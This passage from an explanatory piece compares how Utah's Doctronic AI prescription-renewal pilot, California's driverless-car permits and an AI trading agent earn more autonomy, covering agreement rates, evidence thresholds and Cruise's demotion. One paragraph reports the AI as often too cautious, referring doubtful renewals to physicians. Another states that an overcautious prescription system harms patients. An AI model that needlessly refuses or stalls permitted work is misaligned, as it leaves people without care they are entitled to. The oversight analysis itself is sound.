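The choice between 91% and 97% could decide a promotion. If the ceiling for corrections were 5%, as in the earlier example of a trading agent, the AI would fail at 91% and pass at 97%. The 97% figure is also more lenient than it looks, because a renewal counts against the AI only if both physicians object. If each physician overlooked 20% of mistakes, the first would miss 20% and the second would miss a fifth of the rest, so 36% of mistakes would count as correct. An owner who uses a second reviewer should decide beforehand how to count disagreements.

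Utah officials have a reasonable reply. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, they reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful doctors disagree about a patient, an AI can't agree with both.

A bigger weakness is that the physicians judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent operation, both physicians might miss it. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The Office has since started an independent review.

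After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, the risk ranged from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

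After about seven months, Doctronic was still in phase 1, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz was telling Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because it had often been too cautious. That might be good for patients, but the existing track record would not cover the tuned system. The 91% agreement rate comes from an AI that passed 28% of requests to a physician, and the extra renewals would come from the doubtful cases that it had been passing on. The Utah agreement has no rule for restarting the count after such a change. Mello has warned that once an organization has accepted an AI tool, its vendor may be able to change it a good deal with less scrutiny, a similar problem that TechTarget calls scope creep.

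### Objections from doctors

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new assessment of doses, side effects and whether the medicine still works, and that without one patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

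The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. This is a good answer to the call for suspension, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should ever move to phase 2, which is what worries most of the critics. The American College of Physicians opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of their safety. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, rejects the idea that renewals are low-risk administrative work.

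Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have asked for data on refills before the launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's main evidence was its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new patient is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner, so the study was weak evidence that the AI could handle refills. It was probably enough to justify phase 1, in which a physician could catch the AI's mistakes.

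Another dispute was about the information available to the AI. The prescription database shows which medicines a pharmacy dispensed, but not blood tests, blood pressure readings or notes from a recent hospital stay. In its May memorandum, the Office accepted that the missing information matters most for long-term illnesses, which are the ones the pilot covers. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records rather than require it. According to one estimate in the memorandum, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a requirement could shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The Office also noted that pharmacists in most states can already issue some refills from dispensing records alone.

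An overcautious prescription system can harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Delay does much less harm with a trading agent, so its owner can wait longer for evidence.

The doctors did persuade the Office to narrow the AI's mandate. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine. For three blood thinners, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply of only 30 days, a physician's visit at about day 90, and current blood tests on file. No reported injury had prompted these proposals. The Office acted because doctors explained how a patient could be harmed. The owner of a trading agent can also restrict it before a loss occurs, for example by blocking it from selling options.

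Utah has meanwhile widened the program by approving three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, October 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### California's permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers. These are the main steps under the rules that applied to the company Cruise, whose permits the DMV suspended in 2023.

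| Permit | Agency | What the company may do | What it must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Test with a trained person ready to take over | Earlier tests under controlled conditions, driver training, $5 million of insurance or equivalent |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Test with nobody in the driver's seat | Tests that simulate the intended roads and conditions, a remote link to the car, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
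| Deployment | DMV | Use the cars outside a test program | Test results, and the company's certification that the cars are safe for the stated conditions |
| Passenger pilot, with or without a driver | Commission | Carry passengers free of charge | The matching DMV permit |
| Driverless passenger deployment | Commission | Charge fares | A DMV deployment permit and a passenger safety plan |

The DMV's permits work much like a trader's mandate. A deployment permit sets the areas, types of road, speeds and weather conditions the cars are allowed to drive in, and the company needs approval to go beyond them. Companies must report crashes within ten days. During testing, they must also report each year how often a person or the system ended automated driving.

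These rules didn't set a number of miles or a maximum crash rate for moving to the next stage. Draft rules that the DMV published in 2025 included a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. They would also let the agency restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed instead of suspending its permit. Since 1 July 2026, a separate state law has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices could give regulators a record of the cars' driving that doesn't come from the company.

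### The demotion of Cruise

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, reached the last of these stages in August 2023, when the Commission voted 3–1 to let it and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

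On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The agency learned about the dragging from another government body and received the full video ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The Commission suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars the same day.

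The company gave a different account of the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the whole video but had trouble with the internet connection. The firm didn't find that they had set out to deceive anyone, but it found that they had relied on the video instead of describing the dragging. It also criticized the company's poor leadership and hostile attitude towards regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Its chief executive had resigned a year earlier, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

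The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a driver, so the company returned to an earlier stage instead of leaving the program. This is a sensible way to demote a system, because it can keep producing evidence while a person prevents most of the harm. The demotion was severe because the regulator could no longer trust the record. Engineers can fix and test how a car pulls over, but one misleading report casts doubt on the others, as a hidden trade does at a bank.

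### How many miles are enough

In 2016, the research organization RAND published *Driving to Safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, with 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

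Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives about 3.9 million miles without an injury. The DMV's proposed minimum of 50,000 miles is much too low even for that, and can at best show basic competence. At the average human rate, a car would have about 0.04 reported injuries over that distance, so a car much worse than a human driver could easily complete it without an injury.

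Waymo has since driven enough miles for researchers to compare some of its crash rates reliably with those of human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars with human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for the streets where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

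Those differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison still depends on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported, and the result applies only to the places and conditions in the study. It also can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because at the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance.

Waymo changed its software many times, so the study describes a series of versions. Regulators don't send the company back to the first permit after every update. That seems reasonable for a company that tests each version thoroughly, but one bad update could quickly reach the whole fleet, much as new code reached most of Knight Capital's servers.

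### What carries over to trading

| | Prescription renewals in Utah | Driverless cars in California | An AI trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of evidence | Renewals a physician has checked | Miles driven and crashes | Trading days without a breach |
| Worst harm | Injury or death | Injury or death | Loss of money, sometimes other people's |
| Who can promote | The AI office, with the licensing division | The DMV for driving, the Commission for passengers | The owner, or a firm's risk managers |
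| What a promotion covers | One group of medicines | Stated areas and driving conditions | Whatever the owner specifies |

A driverless car's safety record is easier to measure than the quality of prescription renewals. A crash usually leaves damage that somebody reports, but a physician has to judge whether a renewal was right, and two physicians may disagree. Trading has both kinds of evidence. A purchase above the limit is as easy to identify as a crash, but deciding whether an agent followed the intent of its instructions requires judgment.

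The Office's policy is to demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm and be harder to undo. By that test, trading is a fairly good place to try staged autonomy, because the deposit in a cash account caps the loss. Limiting the size of a driverless fleet reduces the number of crashes, but no setting on a car can limit how severe an injury is, and any crash can still kill someone. Utah's 30-day supply of blood thinners is closer to a trading limit because it restricts how long a mistake can continue, though a patient could have a serious bleed within a week.

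Feedback is also quicker in trading than in prescribing. The owner knows within seconds what price the agent got, and by the evening what the position is worth. An unsuitable medicine may take months to cause harm, and the patient may never connect the harm to the renewal. But quick feedback helps only with what the broker's records show, so an insider trade can go unnoticed for as long as a bad prescription.

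Neither Utah nor California lets a company decide for itself when its system gets more autonomy. Utah's arrangement is weaker in one respect, because the Office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, and its medical board can only advise. In California, either of two agencies can stop a driverless taxi service. The owner of a retail trading account has no such second check unless they arrange one.

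Trading lacks the relatively stable conditions of driving and prescribing. A street in San Francisco is much the same in March as in February, and a blood pressure tablet works the same way even if the patient's health has changed. Markets change more abruptly, partly because other traders respond to what an agent does, so a trading record goes out of date faster.

A trading firm also can't gather evidence faster by adding agents, as Waymo can by adding cars. RAND's estimate of 12.5 years for a hundred cars falls to 15 months for a thousand, because the cars meet different streets, drivers and weather. A thousand copies of a trading agent all trade under the same market conditions each day. They may reveal rare software faults sooner, but if share prices don't crash that year, none of them will have traded through a crash.
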